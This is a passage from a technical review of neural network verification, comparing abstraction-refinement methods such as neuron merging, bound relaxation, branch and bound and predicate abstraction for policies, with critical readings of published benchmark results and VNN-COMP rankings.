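The results for Planet show how much the choice of baseline verifier matters. On MNIST with a pixel change of 0.05, Planet alone solved all 25 queries in an average of 21 minutes, while NARv with Marabou solved 20 and averaged more than two hours. An engineer using Marabou would have gained more here by switching to Planet than by adding abstraction. On CIFAR-10, however, Marabou alone solved 16 queries and Planet alone solved only one.

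Liu and colleagues say they chose Marabou because it was the most efficient of the 13 tools in the 2021 verification competition, but the competition's results don't support this. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) ranked Marabou fifth overall, with 339 points to the winner's 780, and third on ACAS Xu. The table that Liu and colleagues cite lists each tool's fixed overhead, which the organisers subtract from its running times. Marabou had the lowest overhead, at 0.2 seconds, but this is little guide to how fast it solves a query. Its results also disagreed with those of other tools 26 times, more often than any other entrant's.

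The competition included the MNIST network that Liu and colleagues used and two deeper ones. On these three networks, with pixel changes of 0.03 and 0.05, the winning tool solved 70 of 90 queries within time limits of two to five minutes. Marabou solved 54 and came sixth. The hardware and images differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with NARv's, but they suggest a better verifier could have solved many of the same queries in minutes without merging.

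*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) tests smaller networks with stronger verifiers, including the top two in the 2021 ranking. Its method removes only neurons whose state is the same for every input in P. A neuron that is always inactive contributes nothing. A group of neurons that are always active computes a linear function, so the program can replace the group with a smaller one. The network's output stays exactly the same, so there are no spurious counterexamples and no need for refinement.

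On twelve image classifiers, the reduced networks were on average 10.6 times smaller, and the same verifiers ran faster on them. The largest network shrank from 286,820 neurons to about 7,200 in 3.5 seconds. A fully connected MNIST network with 1,536 neurons kept about 990 of them. A verifier never has to split cases on a neuron with a fixed state, so most of the time saved probably comes from doing less arithmetic per case. Since this reduction takes seconds and loses nothing, an already reduced network would be a fairer baseline for methods that merge neurons.

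### Conflicting results for the 2020 method

Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the 2020 method, using Marabou for both. They ran 900 robustness queries on ACAS Xu for each of four input changes, with a limit of one hour per query. The table shows the version of the 2020 method that starts by merging everything it can. Sizes are the average number of hidden neurons in the final network, counting only solved queries. The full network has 300 hidden neurons.

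| Input change | 2020 method: solved | Average time | Size | NARv: solved | Average time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 1,373 s | 828 | 888 | 50 s | 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 1,980 s | 824 | 881 | 88 s | 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 2,836 s | 784 | 893 | 105 s | 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 3,035 s | 684 | 886 | 169 s | 229 |

This version's average time was 17.9 to 27.6 times NARv's. The average for the other version, which uses sample inputs to decide when to stop merging, was 12.6 to 22.2 times NARv's. The paper's abstract gives a range of 11.6 to 26.6 because Liu and colleagues subtract 1 from each ratio. For the largest input change, the 667 unsolved queries, each counted at the one-hour time limit, account for about 2,670 seconds of the 2020 method's 3,035-second average.

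This experiment shows that NARv is much faster than the earlier abstraction method. It does not show that abstraction saves time on these queries, because it includes no results for Marabou on the full networks.

The network sizes are also puzzling. Across both versions, the 2020 method's final networks averaged 684 to 887 hidden neurons, two to three times as many as the full network. In Elboher and colleagues' robustness tests, the method had ended with 104 neurons in total. Liu and colleagues attribute the large sizes to the step that copies each neuron up to four times, but the method already included that step in 2020.

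Several differences between the experiments could have contributed:

- Elboher and colleagues picked inputs where the best advisory had a large lead, and asked only whether the second-best could overtake it. Liu and colleagues checked whether the classification stays the same, which may involve all four rival advisories. A coarse network is more likely to be sufficient for the easier question.
- The input change was 0.1 in 2020 and 0.01 to 0.04 in 2022. A larger change makes a proof harder, which should have led to larger networks in 2020. However, it can also produce more real violations, and the loop stops as soon as it finds one.
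- The time limit was 20 hours in 2020 and one hour in 2022. A longer limit lets the loop finish more queries on large networks, so this difference should also have made the 2020 average larger.
- The groups may have used different versions of Marabou. Another version can return other counterexamples, which lead the loop to split other neurons.
- The 2020 figure includes input and output neurons, but there are only about ten of these.

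The choice of queries seems the most plausible explanation, but neither group tested it. The gap can't come from differences in which queries the loop solved, because the average of 104 covers 89% of the 2020 queries and the average of 828 covers 98% of the 2022 ones.

Results also differ on the best way to begin. Merging everything was almost always faster in the 2020 experiments, but in tests by Liu and colleagues it solved fewer queries than using sample inputs and was slower for all four input changes.

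Even the group that developed the 2020 method got very different results with it. Two of its 2022 papers use the method as a baseline for 20 robustness properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with the same processor model and a two-hour limit. The baseline ran out of time on 116 of 900 queries in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022), and on 501 in the tests of Cohen and colleagues. An improvement will therefore look much larger when measured against the second baseline.

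### Whether the time includes building the abstraction

The 2020 times include only the time Marabou spent on queries. Elboher and colleagues report that choosing which neurons to merge took negligible time compared with the queries. This is plausible for a query that takes 1,000 seconds, but less so for one that takes 0.026 seconds. If building the abstraction took even one second, the ratio of 580 for the robustness queries would fall to about 15.

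*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) uses a different kind of abstraction. It replaces activation functions, whose shapes the network learns in training, with simpler functions made of straight pieces. Computing the best such abstraction can take a significant share of the total time, especially for small networks, but the method still saved time overall in many of the paper's tests. Engineers can also compute the abstraction once and reuse it for many queries, such as robustness checks around a large set of test images.

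With the 2020 merging rule, one fully merged network could likewise serve for every query about the same output. Networks with frozen neurons or intervals depend on P, so a query about other inputs generally needs a new network.

Ladner and Althoff spend little time building the smaller network because they construct it during verification, one layer at a time. They report that verification time falls roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. This claim is more modest than the ratios for Marabou, and it fits their verifier, which passes a set of possible values through the network once instead of searching through cases. In an exact search, removing a few neurons can eliminate a very large number of cases.

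Refinement itself takes time. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers networks that read their input step by step and carry information from one step to the next. Its abstraction consists of bounds on the neurons. Each refinement splits a case in two, and the program then has to recompute the bounds for all later steps in both branches. Refinement certified more inputs but was slower than the abstraction alone in every configuration. The baseline here is a single pass of an incomplete method, which is much faster than the exact check used as the baseline in the Marabou experiments.

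### Reusing work from earlier rounds

In the basic loop, the verifier starts each round from scratch, even though the new network differs from the previous one by only a few neurons. It may therefore search the same cases many times.

Elboher, Cohen and Katz carry some conclusions over to the next round. Suppose the verifier has shown that the merged network has no counterexample in which a certain merged up neuron is active. The loop then splits this neuron into neurons 1 and 2. In the new network, there can be no counterexample in which both are active:

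1. The merged neuron's value is at least as high as that of either original neuron. If neurons 1 and 2 are both active for some input, the merged neuron is active for that input too.
2. The merged network's output is at least as high as the new network's. If the input breaks the limit in the new network, it also breaks it in the merged one.
3. So the input would be a counterexample of the merged network with the merged neuron active, and the verifier has already ruled this out.

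In their example, the limit is 14. The verifier finds no counterexample when the merged neuron is active, but it finds one at the input (0, 1) when the neuron is inactive. The merged network outputs 16 there and the full network outputs 9, so the counterexample is spurious and the loop splits the neuron. In the next round, once the verifier assumes that neuron 1 is active, it can immediately set neuron 2 to inactive.

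This rules out only one of the four combinations of states for the two neurons. It applies only if the verifier made the same case splits elsewhere in both rounds, and fixed every up neuron in the later layers as active and every down neuron there as inactive. The technique also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the basic loop can use any verifier as it is.

Elboher, Cohen and Katz compared it with the 2020 method on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a time limit of two hours. Of these queries, 900 were about robustness and 180 were about other safety properties.

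| | 2020 method | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Out of time | 125 | 102 |
| Faster by more than five seconds | 119 | 188 |
| Solved only by this method | 5 | 28 |
| Average number of search states visited | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The number of search states fell by 21.5%, but the time savings were smaller and less consistent. Recording and looking up earlier conclusions took an average of 82 seconds out of 885, or more than 9% of the running time. The comparison includes this time, which makes it fairer than one that counts only the queries. The baseline is again the earlier abstraction method, so the experiment doesn't show how either version compares with checking the full network.

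Carrying results forward is simpler when each refined network is guaranteed to be tighter than the previous one. The interval method doesn't guarantee this by itself, because keeping more neurons may also change which ones are removed. Bassan and colleagues ensure it by removing only neurons that were also removed from the previous network. The new range of outputs then lies inside the old one, so anything the verifier has proved about the old range still holds.

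### Raising the limit

Cohen and colleagues try to reduce the number of rounds by raising the output limit when they can show that the merged network's output is always higher than the full network's by some margin. They compared their method with the 2020 method on ACAS Xu, with a two-hour time limit, and on three small MNIST networks (144 to 320 hidden neurons), with a three-day time limit.

| Network | Solved: 2020 method | Solved: raised limit | Faster: 2020 method | Faster: raised limit |
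|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 | 272 | 115 |
| MNIST 1 | 396 | 576 | 127 | 252 |
| MNIST 2 | 230 | 718 | 83 | 134 |
| MNIST 3 | 595 | 529 | 195 | 263 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 | 677 | 764 |

The new method solved 65% more queries overall, but fewer on the third MNIST network. Cohen and colleagues say this is because small changes in a query can greatly change how the verifier searches. On the ACAS Xu queries that both methods solved, the 2020 method was usually faster. It also needed fewer refinement steps on 73 of them, while the new method needed fewer on only two. On MNIST, the new method needed fewer steps on 467 queries and the 2020 method on seven.

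Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer spurious counterexamples. The way they compute the margin suggests another explanation, at least for proofs. They take a lower bound l on the merged network's output and an upper bound u on the full network's output. If l is higher than u, they raise the limit from c to c + l − u. Now suppose the verifier proves that the merged network stays within this new limit:

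1. The merged network's output is at least l, so l ≤ c + l − u.
2. Subtracting l from both sides and rearranging gives u ≤ c.
3. The full network's output never exceeds u, so it never exceeds c.

The bound u was therefore enough to prove the property before the verifier ran. Whenever the loop completes a proof with a raised limit, comparing u with c at the start would have proved the property too. A raised limit can still help the loop find a real violation or change which neurons it splits.

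The results with different bounds fit this explanation. With the loosest of three ways to compute bounds, the new method solved 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the 2020 method. With the two tighter ones, it solved 833 and 851. A better baseline would be the 2020 method with the same bounds computed first. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 65% comes from the abstraction and how much from bounding the full network.

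Cohen and colleagues didn't test the full network because, they write, earlier work had already established that abstraction refinement often beats a direct check. But in 2020, a direct check of the full network had solved 893 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, the same type Cohen and colleagues used, with a 20-hour time limit. Their method left 49 queries unsolved with a two-hour limit. Because the time limits differed, these results don't settle which method is better, but they show that the direct check was still a baseline worth including.

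### Proofs that another program can check

Smaller networks might also reduce the memory and time needed for the proofs that guard against bugs in a verifier. Marabou's proof is a tree with a branch for each case split, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Large proofs use a lot of memory. Writing them also slows the verifier, because it has to switch off any shortcuts that the proof format doesn't support.

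The two-part proofs that Elboher, Isac and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoid some of this overhead. Their loop can use any fast verifier while refining, and generates the two parts only after it finds a sufficient abstraction. If it can't complete either part, it refines the network and tries again.

The interval method produces the abstract network. Marabou can treat each interval as an extra input, or replace the equation for the neuron's sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval.

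The independent checker receives the abstract network ready-made, so it has much less to compute than the verifier. It could therefore use exact arithmetic, which is slower but avoids rounding errors.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect much smaller proofs because the abstract networks have fewer neurons, but they haven't measured the saving. It also isn't guaranteed, since the final verifier call has to run twice if the first run doesn't produce a proof, and the extra inputs or inequalities could make the search harder. If the loop has to restore most of the neurons, the proof could be nearly as large as one for the full network.

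## Refining the bounds instead of the network

Most leading verifiers keep every neuron and simplify the activation functions. This approach, called bound relaxation, also over-approximates the network, but each refinement tightens the bounds on neurons rather than restoring missing neurons.

### Replacing the bend with a triangle

The verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's weighted sum, z, for the inputs in P. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron's state is fixed, so the verifier can treat the neuron exactly.

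If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and the graph of its output has a bend at z = 0. The verifier replaces this graph with a triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and lets the output take any value inside it. The top side of the triangle is the line

u(z − l) / (u − l)

The true output lies on the two lower sides, so the triangle always includes it. At each input, the gap between the top side and the true output is the error the abstraction can add.

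Li and colleagues compare two undecided neurons:

- The first has bounds [−2, 18], so its upper line is 18(z + 2)/20 = 0.9z + 1.8. At z = 8 the line gives 9 and the neuron outputs 8, so the gap is 1.
- The second has bounds [−4, 4], so its upper line is 4(z + 4)/8 = 0.5z + 2. At z = 0 the line gives 2 and the neuron outputs 0, so the gap is 2.

The first neuron has the wider range and the larger triangle, with an area of 18 compared with 8. But if the proof fails at an input where the two sums are 8 and 0, the second neuron contributes twice as much error.

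### From lines to a bound on the output

Lines are more useful than constants because they still depend on the input. In the toy network from the first section, N(x) = max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 2, the constant bound of 4 was too high to prove a limit of 3. The upper lines for the two neurons are 2(x + 1)/3 and (2 − x)/3, which give

M(x) = 2(x + 1)/3 + 2 · (2 − x)/3 = 2

This is the network's true maximum, so the proof succeeds without refinement. As x increases, one line rises and the other falls, and their sum stays the same.

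In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each undecided neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with a lower line if negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that is never lower than N, and its maximum over a range of inputs is easy to compute.

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Every such slope is sound, but some give tighter bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the final bound.

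### Branch and bound

Sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough. Consider this network, with x between −2 and 2:

N(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

Its output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls back to 0. Suppose the limit is 1.2. The upper line for the first neuron is 0.5x + 1. The second neuron has a negative weight, so the verifier uses its lower line, α(x − 1). Together they give the bound

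0.5x + 1 − 2α(x − 1)

With α = 0, the bound reaches 2. The best slope is α = 0.25, which makes the bound 1.5 everywhere. This is still above the limit, so the proof fails.

The verifier can now split the first neuron into two cases:

- If the neuron is active, x is at least 0 and the neuron outputs exactly x. The second neuron's sum now lies between −1 and 1. With α = 0.5, the bound is x − (x − 1) = 1.
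- If the neuron is inactive, x is below 0 and the neuron outputs 0. The second neuron is then inactive too, so the output is 0.

Both cases stay below 1.2, which proves the property. The split eliminated the first neuron's error and narrowed the second neuron's range.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes a bound for each. It closes a case if the bound is low enough, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits another undecided neuron. Once a case has no undecided neurons left, linear programming can settle it, so the method is complete. Closing cases early saves time. With 300 undecided neurons, closing a case after three splits covers all 2^297 combinations of the other neurons' states.

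### Whether branch and bound is a form of CEGAR

Branch and bound resembles a refinement loop, since it starts from an over-approximation and adds detail when a proof fails. However, its usual rules for choosing which neuron to split don't use the spurious counterexample. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while FSB tries several splits and keeps the best. Li and colleagues call splitting without the counterexample "blind refinement" and argue that branch and bound should become a CEGAR loop in which the counterexample determines the next split.

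Branch and bound would still differ from the original hardware loop in two ways. First, the hardware loop refines one model and rechecks it as a whole, whereas branch and bound refines each case separately. A neuron can be split in one case and still relaxed in another, which avoids adding detail where the proof doesn't need it. Second, each split in the hardware loop is guaranteed to remove the counterexample that prompted it. Splitting one neuron removes only that neuron's error, and the other neurons' errors may be enough for the counterexample to remain.

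Ordinary branch and bound is therefore abstraction refinement, but it isn't counterexample-guided. The practical question is whether guidance would make it faster.

### Computing a counterexample and scoring the neurons

The verifier can get a counterexample from the bound by finding the bound's highest point over a box of inputs. This point is always at a corner, where each input is at the top of its range if its weight is positive and at the bottom if its weight is negative. For example, if the bound is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the highest point is (1, 0), where the bound is 4. Li and colleagues state the rule for a lower bound on a safety margin, so their signs are reversed.

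The verifier replays this input on the full network and, if the counterexample is spurious, uses it to choose a neuron.

This takes almost no extra work. Linear programming could find the worst point of the relaxed network exactly, but it usually runs on the main processor and would slow down a verifier that does everything else on a graphics processor (GPU). An attack on the full network is faster, but if it fails, it provides no counterexample to learn from. The corner formula uses only the box of inputs and not the earlier splits, so the point it returns may lie outside the case that the verifier is trying to close.

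Each undecided neuron then gets a score, which is the product of two numbers:

- the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound
- the gap between the neuron's upper line and its true output at the counterexample

A neuron scores 0 if the bound uses its lower line. Li and colleagues reason that α,β-CROWN can already reduce the lower line's error by adjusting its slope, whereas only a split can improve the upper line. If the two neurons in their example both have a coefficient of 1, they score 1 and 2, so the verifier splits the narrower one.

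### Mixed results

Li and colleagues built this rule, DRG-BaB, into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time per query.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.80 s) | 8 (7.07 s) | 6 (10.27 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.18 s) | 52,884 (30.90 s) | 19,768 (19.61 s) |
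| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.66 s) | 48,757 (29.37 s) | 34,936 (26.11 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.53 s) | 996 (9.64 s) | 651 (8.40 s) |

On the Deep network, DRG-BaB reduced the mean number of branches by more than 99% compared with BaBSR, but the mean time by only 28%. The median query with BaBSR needed one branch and still took 8.12 seconds, so most of the time must have gone into work other than branching. A few hard queries account for BaBSR's high mean number of branches.

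On the Wide network, the mean number of branches rose by 58%. DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of these queries, but it needed much larger searches on a few, and 4% of queries timed out, up from 3%. On MNIST, it was at least as fast on only 44% of queries. The median query there needed no branches with any of the rules, so a better rule could save little.

FSB had the fewest branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on three. Li and colleagues treat it as a reference rather than a competitor because it tries out splits, which takes extra time and memory. DRG-BaB had a lower median time than FSB on all four, so it seems better suited to typical queries and FSB to the hardest ones.

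Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the score separately. When they measured the gaps at the centre of the domain instead of at the counterexample, the mean number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one, so using the counterexample helped. But on the Wide network, BaBSR, which doesn't use a counterexample, did better than either version.

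Ignoring the lower line made a larger difference. On the Base network, among queries that both versions solved, including the lower line's error in the score raised the average from 578 branches to 43,855. Replacing the bound's coefficients with gradients from the full network raised the average on the Deep network from 8 to 310,939. These choices depend on how α,β-CROWN computes its bounds, so much of the improvement may come from matching the rule to the verifier rather than from the counterexample.

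### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Narrower inputs give narrower bounds, which indirectly fix the states of more neurons and shrink the remaining triangles. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), that verifier can process tens of thousands of the resulting smaller input boxes at once on a GPU.

Input splitting works best with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give 2^784. Verifiers therefore usually split neurons when they check image classifiers.

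*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) gives an early example of refinement by input splitting, applied to groups (ensembles) of decision trees instead of neural networks. It extends VoTE, a tool that verifies these ensembles. Each tree compares inputs with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which contains an output value. The ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs.

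Suppose one tree outputs 0 if x is below 5 and 3 otherwise, while a second outputs 2 if x is below 5 and 0 otherwise. VoTE first bounds each tree separately, which gives an upper bound of 3 + 2 = 5 on their sum. That bound is inconclusive if the limit is 4, so VoTE divides the inputs according to the first tree's leaves. The sum is 2 when x is below 5 and 3 otherwise, so the property holds. With more trees, VoTE continues one tree at a time and stops dividing a region as soon as its bound is conclusive. The order of the trees is arbitrary, so counterexamples don't guide the refinement here either.

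The baseline was VoTE without the loop, a version that lists every combination of leaves that an input can reach. On a vehicle-collision task, the time for a random forest, which averages the outputs of its trees, fell from 1,637 seconds to 2 with 25 trees of depth 15. On MNIST digits, with changes limited to windows of 5 by 5 pixels, a random forest of 50 trees took 91 seconds instead of 21,041. Gradient boosting machines, which train each tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, gained much less on the digits, where the times in the table imply speed-ups by factors of 1.1 to 3.8. When every pixel could change, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani got no result for either type of ensemble with 75 trees of depth 10.

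### What the leading verifiers use

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the clearest picture of current tools. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, and it won again in 2026. The table combines the 2025 rankings from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) with the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. The 2026 main track had 3,373 queries.

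| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Solved in 2026 | Main refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st | 1st | 3,164 | splits neurons or inputs |
| Vibecheck | – | 2nd | 3,108 | branch and bound on a GPU |
| PyRAT | 3rd | 3rd | 2,679 | splits inputs on small networks, neurons on larger ones |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd | 4th | 2,637 | splits neurons and records combinations that can't work |
| NNV | 5th | 5th | 1,991 | tries increasingly exact methods |
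| CORA | 4th | 6th | 1,776 | splits inputs and neurons |

The tools use different shapes for bounds, but in both years the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that exclude some of the false behaviour the triangles allow. For small networks, it can pass the problem to an exact solver.

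Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Neither it nor PyRAT had incorrect results in 2026, while α,β-CROWN had one result that was either incorrect or missing its counterexample. These counts can miss errors, because the organisers often don't know the right answer and learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

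The competition results also show how much refinement adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was almost unnecessary there. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may account for part of the difference on harder networks.

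### Relaxing bounds or merging neurons

The two families introduce error in different places. Merging changes the weights, so it can add error even for neurons that are always active. This is why merging two such neurons turned 34x into 70x in an earlier example. Bound relaxation adds no error for these neurons, so it proves the property immediately.

Relaxation also does well on the three-neuron example used to explain merging. With a limit of 36, the merging loop had to restore all three neurons. The sum of the three upper lines is

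20.2x₁ − 10.8x₂ + 10.8

which peaks at 31, exactly like the full network. As with freezing, the result is exact only because all three neurons peak at the same input. In the network with the bend at x = 1, the lines alone weren't enough.

Merging shrinks the problem for any verifier, including one whose code the engineers can't change, whereas bound relaxation still has to process the whole network in every case. But the cases in branch and bound are independent, so a GPU can work on many at once, while each round of a merging loop has to wait for the counterexample from the previous round.

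Branch and bound may have to check exponentially many cases, but unlike the merging loop, it never ends up with a network larger than the original.

The two methods can also be combined, as in the interval method that Elboher and colleagues describe for CORA. But the description of CORA's 2026 competition entry doesn't mention this feature, and none of the other entries' descriptions mentions merging neurons.

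No published study appears to have tested merging with refinement against a current GPU verifier on the same queries. The speed-ups reported for merged networks are mostly relative to Marabou or earlier merging methods, so they don't show whether merging would help α,β-CROWN. The competition results don't show this either, because the tools differ in many other ways.

### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

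The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The next table gives the best result by any tool on six of the 2026 benchmarks, some of which contain networks of several sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming controls | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
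| Indoor camera images | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu queries. The image generators are up to about 5,000 times larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but they also have only five inputs, and the queries restrict these to small ranges. The indoor camera benchmark has many inputs, but its queries cover only tiny movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

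The selection of queries also matters. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every query that simple linear bounds could prove. Queries on the digits and small photographs had a time limit of only about 30 seconds each.

Verifiers still fail on some much smaller problems. The organisers took 60 queries from the six robustly trained image classifiers described in the first section, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more.

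### The distance to large language models

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to relax than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply computed values by each other and use exponentials. A verifier needs sound linear bounds for both operations. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support transformers.

The competition's vision-transformer benchmark shows how small the networks in this work are. Its two networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. The α,β-CROWN team kept them this small because transformers are difficult to verify, and also replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. Both networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to verify is that an image's label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

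Some of the image generators also contain vision transformers and are much larger. But the property concerns only five inputs, and it holds if a generated picture shows a vehicle at roughly the requested distance.

A language model with one billion parameters is small by current standards, but it would be about 13,000 times the size of the bigger network in the vision-transformer benchmark. Researchers have started to work on this problem, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that aims to develop bounds for large GPT models.

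Apart from size, another difficulty is that a verifier needs a mathematical property to check. It's easy to write a formula for "the label stays the same", but not for "the chatbot never gives harmful medical advice".

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by verifying a small classifier that could screen messages before they reach a larger model. One version recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into numbers. The classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters.

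Each query in the benchmark starts with many rewordings of one sentence. Sentence-BERT converts each rewording to a vector, and the query uses the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, and a rewording that wasn't used to build the box may fall outside it.

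## Neural policies that act over many steps

A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. In a neural policy, a network takes the state as input and computes a score for each action, and the system carries out the action with the highest score. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them over many trial runs so that they earn more reward.

A policy is safe if no run from a permitted start state ever reaches an unsafe state. Most verification tools check only a single decision. A policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors can add up over a long run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists only three methods in its main comparison that cover more than one step, and there are no standard benchmarks for such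 methods.

### Why errors accumulate over steps

A verifier's errors accumulate too. Suppose a policy steers a vehicle towards the centre of a lane. The state x is the vehicle's position relative to the centre, the policy's action is a = −x/2, and the next state is x + a. Each step halves the distance to the centre, so a vehicle that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

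A verifier that tracks only ranges gets a much wider result. If x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so x + a appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. That range includes the impossible case where x is 1 and a is 0.5. Each later step widens the range by half again. After ten steps it reaches almost 58 in each direction, although the real vehicle is within 0.001 of the centre.

The bounds on the action are already exact here, so splitting neurons to tighten them wouldn't help. Splitting the state does:

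- If x is between 0 and 1, a is between −0.5 and 0, so the next state is between −0.5 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, a is between 0 and 0.5, so the next state is between −1 and 0.5.

In both cases the vehicle stays between −1 and 1. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle never leaves this range.

A verifier can also reduce the error by expressing the action as a linear function of the state, as bound relaxation does. But undecided neurons and nonlinear dynamics (the rules for how the state changes) still add some error at each step. Marzari and colleagues describe a typical method of this kind, whose results become more conservative with more steps.

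Splitting states has a further advantage over splitting neurons when a policy acts over many steps, because a 20-step run contains 20 copies of every neuron but only one start state. Splitting neurons makes more sense when the bounds on a single decision are too loose, or when there are too many inputs to split, as with images.

### Grouping states by yes-or-no conditions

For a vehicle within the range, the lane proof depended only on whether x is at least 0. A condition like this is called a predicate. Predicate abstraction groups together states that satisfy the same predicates from a chosen set, so k predicates produce at most 2^k groups. By the rule of existential abstraction, one group has a transition to another if at least one state in the first has a transition to a state in the second.

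*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapted this method to neural policies. Its policy predicate abstraction keeps a transition from one group of states to another only if the policy selects the transition's action in at least one state where that action leads to the second group. The abstraction therefore omits transitions between groups that are possible in the system but never occur under the policy.

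The program finds these transitions with a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. In one of the paper's examples, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action lowers x by 1 if x ≥ y. The solver looks for a state where x ≥ y holds before the action but not after it, such as x = y = 1. It must also check that the policy selects this action. If the network has three outputs, n₁, n₂ and n₃, and the second belongs to this action, the extra conditions are n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃, along with the equations for all the neurons.

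Each query covers a single decision, so it contains one copy of the network. Bounded model checking searches for an unsafe run of a given length, so its query needs a copy for every step. With 128 hidden neurons, a query about a 20-step run contains 2,560 ReLUs instead of 128.

### How a false path arises

A robot moves on a grid with two rows and ten columns, numbered 0 to 9. It starts in column 0 of the top row, and the whole bottom row is unsafe. In the top row, the policy selects "right" in columns 0 to 3, "left" in columns 4 to 6 and "down" in columns 7 to 9. Moving down would take the robot into the unsafe row, but it always turns back at column 4, so it never reaches column 7.

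The single predicate "the robot is in the bottom row" splits the states into two groups, top and bottom. The policy selects "down" in column 7, so the abstraction has a transition from top to bottom. The start state is in the top group, so the abstraction contains a path from the start to an unsafe state, although the real robot never takes that path.

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand, and their choice greatly affected the running time. Too few predicates led to large groups and slow queries about the network, while too many made the number of groups explode. In 2023, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, automated the choice with a counterexample-guided loop.

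### Two reasons why a path can be spurious

The loop first looks for a run that follows the path's actions from a start state to an unsafe one, ignoring the network. If there is no such run, the abstraction contains a transition that the system can't make at that point. For example, if a wall blocks the way down in columns 0 to 6, the robot can't move down from column 0, whatever the policy selects.

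To remove the path, the program adds the condition that failed, x ≥ 7, where x is the column. It also works backwards through any earlier actions. If the path were "right, down", the program would also add x ≥ 6, because the robot must be in column 6 or higher before it moves right.

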